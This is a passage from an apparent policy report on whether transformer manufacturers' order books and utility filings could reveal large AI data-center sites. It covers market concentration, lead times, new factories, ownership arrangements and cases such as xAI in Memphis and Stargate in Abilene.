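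Counting firms instead of countries changes the result again. Suppose 30 equal Chinese companies share the 60 percent. Each has 2 percent, so together they contribute 30 × 2² = 120 points instead of 3,600. Grouping the state-owned companies under their common owner would give a higher number. Outside China, counting by firm can raise the number, because it combines Hitachi Energy's factories in many countries.

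Counting by plant gives the lowest figures. A firm with 10 percent of the market contributes 100 points, but only 20 if it spreads its output evenly over five plants that are counted separately. Firms are the right unit for someone who reads order books, because a head office can usually report the orders of all its plants. Plants are the right unit for someone who sends inspectors. Countries matter to a government that wants to require reporting or inspections, because it can compel only the companies under its jurisdiction.

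The minimum size is the hardest choice to make with public data. International customs statistics put everything above 10 MVA into one category, so a 12 MVA unit for a factory and a 1,000 MVA unit for a nuclear plant count as the same product. No public dataset gives each maker's share above 100 or 500 MVA. The number of competitors clearly falls as the cut-off rises. A 500 MVA cut-off, for example, would exclude Niagara Power Transformer and Hitachi Energy's Virginia plant, though Hitachi Energy would still count as a maker because of its Quebec plant.

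Market-research companies sell estimates of each maker's share, but the estimates conflict, partly because they use different minimum transformer sizes and some include services. That makes them weak evidence for any claim about a chokepoint. Regional figures show a fairly open market. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*, for example, puts non-European suppliers' share of European power transformers at 42 percent.

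### Where the 60 percent figure comes from

In *Role as transformer producer enhanced*, an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, Zheng (2026) says the IEA estimates that China has about 60 percent of global transformer production capacity. The IEA's own accounts of transformer trade and the transformer shortage give exports, prices and lead times, but not this figure.

The 60 percent figure more likely came from a Chinese industry body. Cai Yiqing, who heads the secretariat of the China Electricity Council's power equipment branch, told Yicai that China makes about 60 percent of all the world's transformers, according to Yicai Global's *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom*. CGTN (2026) also credits Cai with the figure, but as a share of capacity instead of output. The renewable-energy network REN21 repeats the 60 percent in a comparison of Chinese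 manufacturing shares. Another trade association, the China Machinery Industry Federation, gives a more cautious estimate of more than half, according to Xinhua's *China's transformer output exceeds 300b yuan in 2025* (2026).

Cai's phrase "all transformers" means the figure covers everything from large power transformers to the small units that serve a street or an office building. According to Chinese trade data, the country exported 64.6 billion yuan of transformers in 2025 at an average price of 205,000 yuan (about $28,000), which works out to around 315,000 units. A large power transformer costs millions of dollars, so nearly all of these must have been much smaller. Yicai Global and CGTN do not explain whether the 60 percent refers to the number of transformers, their MVA or their value.

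Two rough checks give reason for caution about the estimate that China has 60 percent of the world's transformer capacity. First, Xinhua puts Chinese output in 2025 at more than 300 billion yuan, or about $43.5 billion, and Zheng puts the world market at $103 billion. If both figures cover the same products and the same year, China's share by value is about 42 percent. Second, the IEA puts China's share of world electrical steel production at about a third, which seems too little to supply 60 percent of the world's transformer capacity. Either China imports a lot of steel, many of its factories are idle, or one of the two estimates is wrong.

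China is still very likely the largest maker of large power transformers, since it has by far the biggest program of new high-voltage lines and buys most of the equipment from domestic manufacturers. But the 60 percent figure does not establish its share of large power transformers.

### American dependence on imports

Imports met more than 80 percent of American demand for large power transformers in 2019, according to the Department of Energy's 2022 review. The IEA names Mexico, Europe and South Korea as the main sources, and reports that the value of American imports more than doubled between 2018 and 2023. New American plants may reduce the share of demand met by imports.

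Some of the imports come from American companies, since GE Vernova now owns Prolec GE's Mexican production. Even so, manufacturers abroad have records of most American orders for large transformers, and the governments of Mexico, South Korea and several European countries could in principle require their manufacturers to report them. The transformers also pass through American customs, so the United States could check those reports.

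### The sizes that data centers buy

*Energy Technology Perspectives 2026* describes the market for large power transformers as concentrated. But the IEA estimates that stepping down the supply to a large data center typically requires only 40 to 60 MVA, about the same as for a wind farm with 12 turbines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give a slightly higher range of 50 to 100 MVA for a single data-center transformer.

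Data centers therefore mostly buy transformers of the sizes that many companies make, with regional companies such as Virginia Transformer competing against every maker in the table. Fewer companies compete to supply units rated at 345 kV and above, or at several hundred MVA. A 1,000 MW campus may buy these larger units if it takes power directly from the highest-voltage lines. But an observer who watched only the companies that make them would miss a developer that orders 60 MVA units from a regional factory.

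### What Chinese self-sufficiency hides

Chinese makers can supply all the transformers and high-voltage switchgear for a data center in China without any foreign company. They routinely make the necessary sizes. Chinese utilities commonly buy 110 kV transformers of 50 or 63 MVA, almost exactly what a 100 MW site needs, and 220 kV units of 180 or 240 MVA would suit a larger campus. China also makes the electrical steel, tap changers and bushings for these voltages. Its makers have sometimes bought foreign components for ultra-high-voltage projects, but a data center does not need ultra-high-voltage equipment.

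An inspector with full access to the order books of every maker outside China would see most large transformers bound for American sites but learn almost nothing about sites in China. Orders placed with foreign companies' Chinese plants would add little, even if Beijing allowed the plants to report them, because a buyer who wanted to hide a site could order from TBEA or one of its many Chinese competitors.

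The gap also includes countries that buy from China. Latin America gets nearly two-thirds of its imported power transformers from China, according to the IEA, and China is a key supplier to Africa. Non-Chinese makers would have no record of these orders, though customs officers in the importing country would have a record of each delivery.

This imbalance would be a serious problem for an agreement between the United States and China. An agreement that relied on manufacturers outside China would expose far more of the American buildout than of the Chinese one. Equal treatment would require TBEA, China XD, Baobian and dozens of smaller Chinese companies to open their order books too, and the Chinese government would have to compel them.

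## New factories in Korea, India, Turkey, Mexico and the United States

The average wait for a transformer rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Manufacturers have responded with the industry's biggest factory expansion in decades. Anyone tracking orders needs to know how many of the new factories belong to existing makers of large transformers and how many belong to newcomers.

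### Waits, prices and backlogs

In the second quarter of 2025, American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for a generator step-up transformer, which raises a power plant's output to grid voltage. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* takes both figures from a Wood Mackenzie survey. Wood Mackenzie's own summary, *Mind the gap*, gives 143 weeks for step-up transformers, slightly less than in the previous quarter.

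Most of the newer figures are maximums. Hitachi Energy's chief executive, Andreas Schierenbeck, said in January 2026 that customers still waited up to 40 months for large transformers, according to S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). In May, pv magazine (2026) reported that analysts at the consultancy PwC put the longest waits for high-capacity units at four years. The IEA's survey of industry leaders also found waits of up to four years, twice as long as in 2021, according to *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*. These figures don't show that waits have grown since mid-2025, because an average of 128 weeks (about 29 months) is compatible with a maximum of 40 months or more.

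The research firm Rystad Energy concluded in May 2026 that some of the pressure on supply was easing, according to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*. Lead times and prices had almost stopped rising over the previous year, and Rystad thought the longest waits could shorten within 12 months. Buyers in Europe and North America still waited more than 12 months for units above 20 MVA and more than 24 months for units of 100 MVA or more, and some large units took three to six years. The 60 MVA transformers that suit many data centers are therefore easier to get than the largest ones.

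Prices remain high. Wood Mackenzie found that American power transformers cost 77 percent more in 2025 than in 2019, and the IEA puts the increase at about 75 percent after inflation. Recent European contracts for units of 50 to 100 MVA were priced at $30,000 to $35,000 per MVA. At that price a 60 MVA transformer costs about $2 million, and the three at a 100 MW site cost about $6 million. The 50,000 or more H100s there would cost over a billion dollars, so a developer in a hurry can afford to outbid a utility for an early delivery slot.

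Backlogs suggest similar waits. HD Hyundai Electric had $8.84 billion of unfilled orders at the end of September 2026, up 27 percent in a year (이, 2026, *HD현대일렉트릭 3분기 매출 역대 최대에도 수주는 두 자릿수 감소*). At its third-quarter rate of sales, the company would need about two years and eight months to fill them. New orders fell 19 percent from a year earlier, which the company attributes to unusually heavy ordering in the earlier periods. They still exceeded sales, so the backlog kept growing. Hyosung's backlog rose 71 percent to 18.9 trillion won, or about $13 billion (설, 2026, *효성중공업, 3분기 영업익 2435억원⋯전년 대비 10.8%↑*).

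Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, disputes that factories are the bottleneck. He told Power Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the drawings, and he blames utilities for buying only from companies on their approved lists. Tarver has a commercial interest in saying so, and he counts from the approval of the drawings, while lead times are usually counted from the order. But the Chinese maker JSHP has reportedly delivered 765 kV units to the United States in a year, when some American and European factories quoted three to six years. If buyers who go outside the approved lists can get equipment that quickly, an observer cannot count on several years' notice of every new data center site.

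### What a new factory adds

When Siemens Energy opens a factory in North Carolina, inspectors have another building to visit, but the orders still go into Siemens Energy's books. An observer with access to those books can follow the new plant's work from the day it opens. A company that no other transformer maker controls has its own order book, and the observer needs separate access to it.

Takeovers matter for the same reason. When GE Vernova bought the rest of Prolec GE, no factory closed, but two sets of records came under one owner. Megaproject reports that in India, the solar company Waaree Energies took control of the transformer maker Kotsons. That deal changed which company must answer an observer's questions but left the number of companies the same.

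Worldwide, more than 260 companies make power transformers in about 400 plants. Rystad Energy estimated their combined capacity at 4,700 GVA (a GVA is 1,000 MVA) in 2025. About 90 GVA of new capacity opened that year, nearly 200 GVA was due in 2026, and the total was expected to grow by more than 10 percent by 2028. These totals include transformers much too small for a data center's main substation.

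Expansion is easier for companies that already have customers. Schierenbeck said that Hitachi Energy adds capacity only when its backlog or agreements with buyers already cover the output. A newcomer has no backlog, and utilities are slow to approve a factory without a service record. A Hitachi Energy executive said in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) that specialized factory equipment takes two to four years to arrive. A company that orders equipment at the end of 2026 is therefore unlikely to ship large transformers before 2029, so most of the major suppliers by then will be companies that already make transformers or have announced plans to.

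### South Korea

LS Electric is South Korea's third leading maker, after HD Hyundai Electric and Hyosung. It is better known for switchgear and distribution equipment, but it also makes extra-high-voltage transformers in Busan. *Power equipment makers race to expand US capacity amid AI boom* (Lee, 2026) reports that its sales of these transformers rose 106 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. An observer with access only to HD Hyundai Electric and Hyosung would also need access to LS Electric.

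HD Hyundai Electric raised its stated capacity from 360 to 380 transformers a year after automating part of its core production in Ulsan (홍, 2026, *변압기 호황, 철심 공장까지 바꿨다…전기강판 수요도 ‘꿈틀’*). According to a headline in 이데일리's *유럽 내 데이터센터향 추가 수주 기회 확대 전망…매출 확대 2027년부터* (2026), a further expansion there was to reach full operation in November 2026 and add 40 to 50 units a year. That would raise capacity by up to 13 percent. LS Electric expanded its transformer production in December 2025.

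Korea exported $464 million of large transformers in the third quarter of 2026, up 54 percent from a year earlier, and 62 percent of those exports went to the United States, according to customs data in NewsTomato's *미국서 불티나는 변압기…‘환율·납기’에 실적은 온도차* (2026). The growth seems to come mainly from volume. In September, Korea's exports of medium and large transformers rose 55 percent from a year earlier, while the price per unit rose less than 1 percent, according to 홍's *중대형 변압기 수출 55% 급증⋯美 전력망 수요에 K전력기기 출하 확대* (2026).

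### India

India's main grid runs at up to 765 kV, and substations at that voltage commonly use single-phase transformers of 500 MVA. Three Indian companies build transformers for this grid: the state-owned BHEL; CG Power, part of the Murugappa group; and Transformers and Rectifiers, based in Gujarat. All three can therefore make much larger units than a typical data center needs. BHEL and CG Power have also built transformers for a 1,200 kV test station.

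Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova, Toshiba and TBEA also have factories in India, but these add no new companies to an observer's list. TBEA's plant could still be useful because it puts part of a Chinese company's production under Indian jurisdiction. India could require the plant to report its orders even if Beijing refused to let TBEA disclose its records at home. These reports would cover only what TBEA makes in India, though, and would probably reveal nothing about Chinese data centers.

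CG Power is investing more than $84 million in a new factory for medium and extra-high voltages. Indian exports to Europe have grown quickly since 2020, but Power Peak Digest mentions mainly distribution transformers and circuit breakers. The home market is more important for large power transformers, since India is expanding its own grid. But Rystad Energy lists India, Turkey, South Korea and China among the countries with spare capacity for export.

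India is also a likely source of new order books. It has many medium-sized makers with experience at 132 or 220 kV, and a large home market where they can build the service record that foreign buyers ask for. They do not need a new plant on the scale of Hitachi Energy's to make 60 MVA units, and some can already make them.

### Turkey and Mexico

Turkey's leading independent makers are Astor, in Ankara, and BEST, in Balıkesir. Both build transformers for 400 kV, the highest voltage on the Turkish grid. Europe is a major market for Turkish factories, and its imports of Turkish power transformers have grown nearly eightfold since 2015. Foreign companies also make transformers in Turkey, including GE Vernova, which has a factory in Gebze, near Istanbul. An observer with access to GE Vernova's order book would still need those of Astor and BEST, and all three together would leave out Turkey's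 smaller makers.

Prolec GE is the leading maker in Mexico, and its plants in the Monterrey area now belong to GE Vernova. It makes everything from small distribution transformers to units for 500 kV lines, and sells mostly to the United States. It is investing more than $300 million across several sites, but the Mexican part covers pad-mounted distribution transformers, the small units in metal cabinets beside buildings. Its new plant in Goldsboro, North Carolina, will make medium-sized power transformers. The Brazilian company WEG also builds power transformers in Mexico.

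Mexico ships many transformers to the United States but adds few independent order books. American customs figures show a similar concentration by country. In 2025, Mexico, China, South Korea and Europe together supplied 76 percent of American imports of transformers between 10 and 100 MVA and 70 percent of imports of larger ones, according to Rystad Energy. Brazil is a growing supplier of the rest.

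American policy could change these shares. New restrictions on foreign-made equipment for the high-voltage grid could disrupt a trade worth more than $22 billion since 2025, according to *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* (Kizhakedath, 2026). If the restrictions push buyers away from Chinese suppliers, more American orders will go to companies in allied countries, whose records an American observer could access more easily.

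### The United States

The United States accounts for more than 35 percent of the transformer capacity that companies plan to add worldwide through 2028, by Rystad Energy's estimate. These are the main projects for larger units:

| Owner | Place | Largest units | Planned timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy | Charlotte, North Carolina | large power transformers | production from early 2027 |
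| HD Hyundai Electric | Montgomery, Alabama | 765 kV | second plant complete in April 2027 |
| Virginia Transformer | Muscle Shoals, Alabama | 500 MVA | production from January 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy | South Boston, Virginia | large power transformers | operation from the second half of 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy | Copiah County, Mississippi | 160 MVA, 230 kV | production from 2029 |
| Hyosung | Memphis, Tennessee | 765 kV | expansion under way |

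Hitachi Energy has the two most expensive new plants. In June 2026 it broke ground in South Boston, Virginia, on a $457 million factory that it describes as the country's largest for large power transformers (Hitachi Energy, 2026). The factory should open in the second half of 2028 (Behr, 2025, *Hitachi Energy plans Virginia transformer factory*). In Quebec, the company is spending 270 million Canadian dollars to nearly triple the output of its Varennes plant.

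The Mississippi project is more relevant to data centers. Hitachi Energy is investing $528 million there, its largest US investment so far (Mississippi Business Journal, *Hitachi Energy Expands With $528 Million Investment in Copiah Co*, 2026). The new plant will build transformers of 10 to 160 MVA for up to 230 kV (Walton, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*, 2026), which covers both the 60 MVA and the 120 MVA designs for a 100 MW site. Production should start in 2029 (吳, *日立能源豪擲逾 5 億美元 美國最大投資落腳密西西比州*, 2026).

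Factory start dates can slip. Siemens Energy first planned to start production at its Charlotte plant in early 2026, making 24 large transformers a year and later 57, according to Manufacturing Dive. *Siemens Energy Targets US Transformer Production in 2027, Can Further Expand Factory* (Steitz, 2025) reports that by June 2025 the company expected to start in 2027. It has since decided to expand the plant as part of a $421 million statewide program, according to the City of Charlotte's *Siemens Energy Expands Operations in Charlotte, Creating More Jobs* (2026). To make 57 transformers a year, the plant would need more than one test bed.

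HD Hyundai Electric expects its second Alabama plant to raise its capacity for extra-high-voltage transformers by about half. Hyosung is investing a total of $300 million in Memphis and has formed a joint venture with the American contractor Quanta Services to make high-voltage circuit breakers. LS Electric plans to spend $240 million in the United States by 2030, but mainly on switchgear in Utah and a campus in Bastrop, Texas.

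Virginia Transformer is the only independent American company in the table. Its Muscle Shoals plant will be its seventh and will make units from 2 to 500 MVA, according to *Governor Ivey Announces Virginia Transformer Plant Will Bring 1,100 Jobs* (Alabama Governor's Office, 2026). *Virginia Transformer stacks Alabama's role in America's energy buildout* (Knowles, 2026) notes that the site has its own rail spur. The company already builds units of up to 500 MVA and 525 kV in Rincon, Georgia, according to the Georgia Governor's Office, and a $40 million expansion in that state should raise output by 70 percent. An observer's list of manufacturers should therefore include Virginia Transformer, but the new plant does not add another company to the list.

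None of the projects in the table brings in a new maker of large power transformers. Eaton's $340 million factory in South Carolina comes closest, but it will make three-phase distribution transformers, which are too small for a main substation. The new American factories will add a great deal of capacity and several places to inspect, but all their large units will appear in the order books of companies that already make them.

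### How many companies an observer would have to cover

No public register lists transformer makers by the largest unit they can build, so any count is an estimate. The seven non-Chinese companies among the ten leading makers can all build 500 MVA units, as can BHEL, CG Power, Transformers and Rectifiers, and Virginia Transformer. LS Electric, Fuji Electric, WEG, Efacec and the German-Dutch group SGB-SMIT probably can too, which would make 16 outside China. Smaller makers in Europe, Turkey, Taiwan, Russia and Ukraine could raise that to 20 or 25. China might add 10 to 20 more, including TBEA, China XD, Baobian and JSHP.

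Too many companies make smaller units to count them this way. If half to three quarters of the 260 companies worldwide can build a 60 MVA transformer, there are 130 to 195 such makers. If a quarter to half can build a 100 MVA one, there are 65 to 130. These shares are guesses, but the lower limit of 65 for 100 MVA seems reasonable, because China had at least 30 such makers in 2014 and a list of those elsewhere would easily reach 35.

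The number of manufacturers should rise only slightly by 2029. Some medium-sized companies in India and Turkey may start making larger transformers, but takeovers may reduce the total by a few. The estimates below allow for up to ten more companies at 60 and 100 MVA, and up to five more at 500 MVA.

| Size of unit | Independent companies in late 2026 | Independent companies around 2029 |
|---|---|---|
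| 60 MVA | 130–195 | 130–205 |
| 100 MVA | 65–130 | 65–140 |
| 500 MVA | 30–45 | 30–50 |

The number of companies an observer needs to cover thus depends much more on the size of the unit than on the new factories. Covering every possible supplier of a 60 MVA transformer requires access to roughly four times as many companies as covering only 500 MVA units. There are fewer companies to cover for large transformers made in the United States. The five owners in the table of American projects and GE Vernova would probably account for most of that production in 2029, and four of those six companies are headquartered abroad.

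## Who orders and owns the transformers

The buyer in a transformer maker's order book is often a local utility, developer, landlord or construction contractor rather than the company whose chips the transformer will power. Who orders the transformer at a given site depends mainly on where the utility's property ends and the customer's begins.

### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who signs the transformer order | Who pays | Who holds the substation drawings | Name the manufacturer sees |
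|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility builds and owns the whole substation | Utility | Utility, which recovers the cost from its customers | Utility | Utility |
| Utility owns the switching station, customer owns the transformers | Customer | Customer, who often also advances the cost of the switching station | Each for its own part | Customer or its project company |
| Customer owns everything beyond the line | Developer or landlord | Developer or landlord, who recovers the cost from tenants | Developer or landlord | Developer, landlord or project company |
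| Customer builds the substation and hands it over | Customer or its contractor | Customer, with later refunds | Customer first, then the utility as well | Customer or contractor |
| Contractor or broker buys for the customer | Contractor or broker | Customer, through the contractor or broker | Contractor, then the owner | Contractor or broker |

The manufacturer always has its own drawings of the transformer. The substation drawings show how many transformers the site has and which buildings they feed.

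Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia, often builds and owns the whole substation. At Centreport in Stafford County, for example, Dominion will acquire the land and build a station that lowers 230 kV to 34.5 kV for a data center (Virginia State Corporation Commission order, 2025). Dominion will therefore own the main transformers, and their maker will deal only with Dominion. Federal regulators want large customers to pay more of the cost of such work. Their 2026 orders call for agreements under which these customers guarantee a minimum payment, according to the law firm White & Case.

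Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the main utility in northern California, often builds only a switching station, which connects lines and isolates faults but does not change the voltage. The customer takes the power at 115 or 230 kV and lowers the voltage with its own transformers. PG&E's *Advice 7853-E*, a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), describes a switching station for a 49.5 MW Amazon site in Gilroy. PG&E plans another for a Google site in San Jose, which has a load of 250 MW according to the CPUC's *Resolution E-5455* (2026). PG&E also agreed to review Microsoft's substation design for a 90 MW site, according to the CPUC, so both companies have those drawings.

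The manufacturer learns the most when a developer orders directly. In July, Hitachi Energy (2026) announced an order for the grid connection of a data center that Kauri CAB Digital Infrastructure is developing in Frankfurt. Hitachi Energy therefore knows who the developer is, which city the data center is in, and what the order is for.

A transformer maker learns least when an intermediary places the order. For example, ON.energy, which makes backup power systems, ordered small transformers from Prolec GE to install with its equipment at various AI data centers. Prolec GE could fill that order without knowing where each unit would end up. That is harder with a large transformer, because the maker designs it for a particular site, but a broker can still keep the end user's name out of the contract.

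### Why developers buy for themselves

Developers that buy their own transformers do so mainly to save time. Obikwelu explains in *The New Large-Load Compact* that a developer may want power within one or two years, while a utility may need several years to finish its studies, obtain transformers and build. A developer that buys its own can order them before the utility has finished its studies. It can also pay extra for early delivery and, unless the utility will later own the equipment, use manufacturers that the utility has not approved.

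Charlton writes in *The substation is no longer someone else's problem* that data center companies used to treat the substation as the utility's responsibility, but increasingly buy and build their own high-voltage equipment and sometimes operate it. He runs a company that tests such equipment, so he benefits from this trend. Amazon, a buyer, provides better evidence in testimony collected in the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *En Banc Hearing Concerning Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2025), where it asked for faster connections for customers willing to build substations at their own expense.

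Utilities have reasons both to resist and to accept customer-owned substations. Regulators let utilities earn a return on the equipment they finance, so a utility forgoes that return when the customer owns the substation. Faults in a customer's equipment can also disturb the rest of the grid. But a utility may lack the engineers or capital to build every substation developers want. And if the customer pays for the substation and the project fails, the customer bears most of the loss.

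As a compromise, the developer can build the substation and then hand it over to the utility. The developer controls the schedule, and the utility gets equipment built to its own standards. However, when the developer STACK Infrastructure agreed to build a switching station for PG&E, California's consumer advocate objected that PG&E should not earn its normal return on a station that STACK had financed. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution E-5447* (2026) approved the contract and left the question of PG&E's return to a separate federal rate case.

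### Contracts signed before anyone names a site

Long waits have led buyers to use slot reservations, in which they pay to hold a place in the production schedule and specify the equipment later, once they know exactly what they need. The best-documented cases involve gas turbines. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that GE Vernova signed agreements for 21 gigawatts of gas equipment in the first quarter of 2026, of which 19 were reservations and only 2 were firm orders. The oil company Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it agreed to supply their power to a Microsoft data center in West Texas. When Chevron placed the order, GE Vernova could not have linked the turbines to Microsoft.

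Transformer buyers are using framework agreements more often. These set the terms and expected volume for several years, and the buyer orders each batch separately. In July 2025 the German utility E.ON signed a deal with Hitachi Energy for up to $700 million of power and distribution transformers (Hitachi Energy, 2025). Sweden's grid operator, Svenska kraftnät, has an eight-year agreement with the same company (Latief, 2024). The IEA recommends long-term agreements because they help buyers secure equipment and encourage manufacturers to expand.

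A data center's transformers could easily go unnoticed in an agreement of this size. The three 60 MVA units for a 100 MW site cost about $6 million, less than 1 percent of the E.ON deal's value.

A utility can also order several identical units at once. Finland's grid operator, Fingrid, ordered seven 400 MVA transformers in June 2026, with an option for two more, according to Transformer Technology's *Hitachi Energy and Fingrid Sign Agreement for Seven 400 kV Power Transformers* (2026). The order is part of a program to strengthen the national grid. If some of the new capacity eventually supplies a data center, that data center need not appear in the order.

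The manufacturer learns about the site in stages. A reservation gives it the buyer's name, a rough size and a delivery period. It needs the full specification before it starts the design, and an address before delivery. Since a factory takes only a few months to build the unit, a buyer could hold a slot for two years and reveal the location in the last year. An observer relying on early orders for warning would then know that a company planned to build something large, but not where. A company with several sites could also give the slot to whichever one was ready first.

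### xAI in Memphis

Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, distributes power it buys from the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). According to MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025), an existing substation could supply only 8 MW of the 150 MW that xAI requested for the first stage of Colossus, so the other 142 MW required a new substation. xAI paid for the substation and for upgrades to the transmission system.

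xAI was to spend $24 million on the substation, recover the money through monthly rebates from MLGW, and then transfer ownership to the utility, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Utility firm MLGW defends support of xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee*. MLGW's account does not show whether xAI, the utility or a contractor signed the transformer order, so a search of the manufacturers' records for xAI's name could miss the site.

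But the project was hard to hide in Memphis. TVA's board had to approve the power supply, which it did in November 2024. TVA's chief executive, Jeff Lyash, said it could not refuse a request from its customer MLGW but could set conditions, according to Louisville Public Media's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement for Elon Musk's supercomputer* (2024). One condition was that xAI use less power when demand on the grid was high. Journalists later obtained xAI's electricity bills. The Daily Memphian's *From partial records to massive bills* (2026) reports that consumption rose in April 2025, when the site appeared to connect fully to the new substation.

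The substation was supplying 150 MW by May 1, 2025, less than a year after the project was announced, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). American buyers were waiting more than two years on average for a new power transformer, so someone must have already had a production slot, found a manufacturer with a much shorter wait, or used existing units. TVA's approval would also have been a poor guide to the date of the order, because the second substation was already under construction in 2025 while TVA's board was still considering its power supply.

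### The Abilene campus

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, involves many more companies. Lancium owns the land and electrical infrastructure, while Crusoe leases land from Lancium and builds the data centers, according to Baxtel's *Lancium*. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Lancium collects a fee for each megawatt it allocates, whether or not the tenant uses the power, according to slides it presented to a grid-planning group in May 2025 (Lancium, 2025). The local transmission company, AEP, and the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, approved the 1,200 MW connection.

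The contractor Mortenson built both substations. Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development* describes the company's role as engineering, procurement and construction, so the transformer orders may be in the name of Mortenson or Lancium, neither of which develops AI.

Mortenson began the 200 MW substation in May 2022, more than two and a half years before the announcement of Stargate. An inspector who found the transformer order and questioned Lancium at the time could not have learned that OpenAI would use the site. In 2024 Mortenson expanded the substation with a main transformer from a nearby substation, so that unit required no new order.

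The second substation takes power at 345 kV and can deliver 1,000 MW. Construction started in the spring of 2025, and Mortenson switched on the first of its five main transformers on December 19. Three of the five were temporary because the permanent ones were not yet available. The substation reached full operation with the temporary units by March 10, 2026, and Mortenson planned to finish replacing them by October.

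This substation needs 1,053 MVA under the sizing rule. One of its five transformers is a spare that runs along with the others, so the remaining four must be able to supply the full load. Each must therefore carry about 263 MVA, which makes it a large power transformer by any definition.

The temporary units also mean that counting deliveries can overstate a substation's capacity. Eight transformers would have reached a site with five positions. Someone who assumed that all eight were permanent and that one was a spare would overestimate the capacity by 75 percent if they were all the same size.

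Building records were more informative about the campus. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists one building under the code name "Project Plaid", but also gives the street address, a cost of $292 million and the name "Crusoe Building 3". Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) uses such filings to estimate when each of the eight buildings opened.

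Lancium is using the same arrangement in Childress County, Texas, where it will provide the power infrastructure for a 1,000 MW campus. The campus's user is an unidentified technology company, according to EnergyCapitalHTX. A manufacturer could know about Lancium's involvement, the location and the size of every transformer there without knowing whose AI models the campus will run.

### What utility filings contain

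Californian filings usually name the customer. PG&E's *Advice 7653-E* (2025) concerns a switching station for STACK's 90 MW data center in San Jose, which will have a power factor of 0.98. The site therefore needs about 92 MVA, which two 50 MVA transformers could supply, with a third as a spare. The contract is confidential, including more than 180 pages of technical specifications. It covers the 115 kV switching station that PG&E will own, so even the full text might not describe the transformers that STACK will own.

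STACK and PG&E signed the contract in May 2023, but observers had to wait more than two years for it to become public. PG&E notified the regulator of the construction a year after signing and submitted the contract in July 2025. The regulator approved it in March 2026, a month before the station was due to open.

Project companies make the search harder. PG&E's list of special contracts has entries for STACK and for "SI SVY01PG&E, LLC". The second is probably STACK's project company, since the types of agreement and the dates match those for the San Jose site. PG&E's *Advice 7919-E* (2026) concerns a 97.3 MW data center for GIC San Jose LLC, a Delaware company, and gives the site's street address. An observer who cannot find out who owns such a company can still use the address to order satellite images.

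In Virginia, filings often omit the customer's name but give the location and load. Dominion Energy sought approval for lines and substations to serve "Customers A and B" in Chesterfield County, who had requested about 800 MW, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission. The *Dominion Local Plan* (2025) includes a data center complex in Bristow that would start with 0.7 MW in May 2026 and reach 111 MW by 2029. Dominion first presented that request in March 2023, more than three years before the start date and earlier than many transformer orders would have revealed the site.

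Such records exist because a regulator or planning body has to review a new line or an unusual contract. Standard contracts could lead to fewer such records. PG&E filed the STACK contract partly because it had no approved standard form for this kind of work. In July 2025 the California Public Utilities Commission approved an interim rule for high-voltage connections (*CPUC Streamlines Electric Grid Connections for High-Energy Users Like Data Centers*, 2025). PG&E has since drawn up a standard agreement that records the applicant, address, megawatts, power factor and starting month. It would still have this information if it no longer had to publish each case. As of May 2026, PG&E was still making individual filings.

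### Combining order books with utility records

When a utility buys the transformers, the manufacturer may see only another order from a regular customer, and an observer then has to look for the site in the utility's filings. When a developer buys them, the manufacturer gets a buyer's name and eventually an address, but the buyer may be a shell company, and the developer may not have to make public filings. Matching manufacturers' order records with utility filings would work better than using either alone. An order for three transformers at 230 kV is much more informative if a utility has reported a new 100 MW customer nearby for the same year.

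A government looking for large sites in its own country can get most of this information more easily from the utilities, because every site that takes 100 MW from the grid has to request it, whoever buys the transformers. The manufacturers' records would mainly help to check the utilities' reports and to find sites that generate their own power.

A government that controls its country's utility, however, can make an undeclared cluster hard for a rival government to find. It can keep the connection request secret and have the utility take the transformers from a bulk order. A foreign manufacturer would then know the utility's name and perhaps the address of a warehouse. To find the cluster, inspectors would need the utility's records of where it installed each transformer, which the government could withhold or falsify.

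## Telling data-center orders from other orders

Utilities, power stations, wind and solar farms, and factories order many of the same types of transformers as data centers. Anyone reading a manufacturer's order book would have to work out which orders were for data centers, and the buyer's name often would not show this. The difficulty depends on how many orders come from other buyers and how closely those orders resemble a data center's.

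### Who else buys large transformers

No public dataset appears to divide orders for large transformers by type of customer. The available figures cover growth, spending or electricity use instead.

Utilities buy transformers to expand the grid and replace old units. Worldwide investment in transmission grew 10 percent in 2023 to $140 billion, and the IEA estimates that it would have to exceed $200 billion a year by the mid-2030s under current policies.

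American demand for the generator step-up transformers used at power stations rose 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, compared with 116 percent for substation transformers, according to Wood Mackenzie data cited in *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026). S&P Global counts 51 GW of gas turbine orders in 2025 and another 18 GW in the first quarter of 2026, whereas annual orders had stayed at or below 11 GW for years up to 2023. Some of these turbines will power data centers, so growth in computing also leads to orders for step-up transformers.

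Wind and solar developers are another large group. In 2024 the IEA tracked 1,650 GW of advanced-stage wind and solar projects worldwide that were waiting for a grid connection. By comparison, Wood Mackenzie expects American data center capacity to grow by 86 GW between 2026 and 2030, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities.

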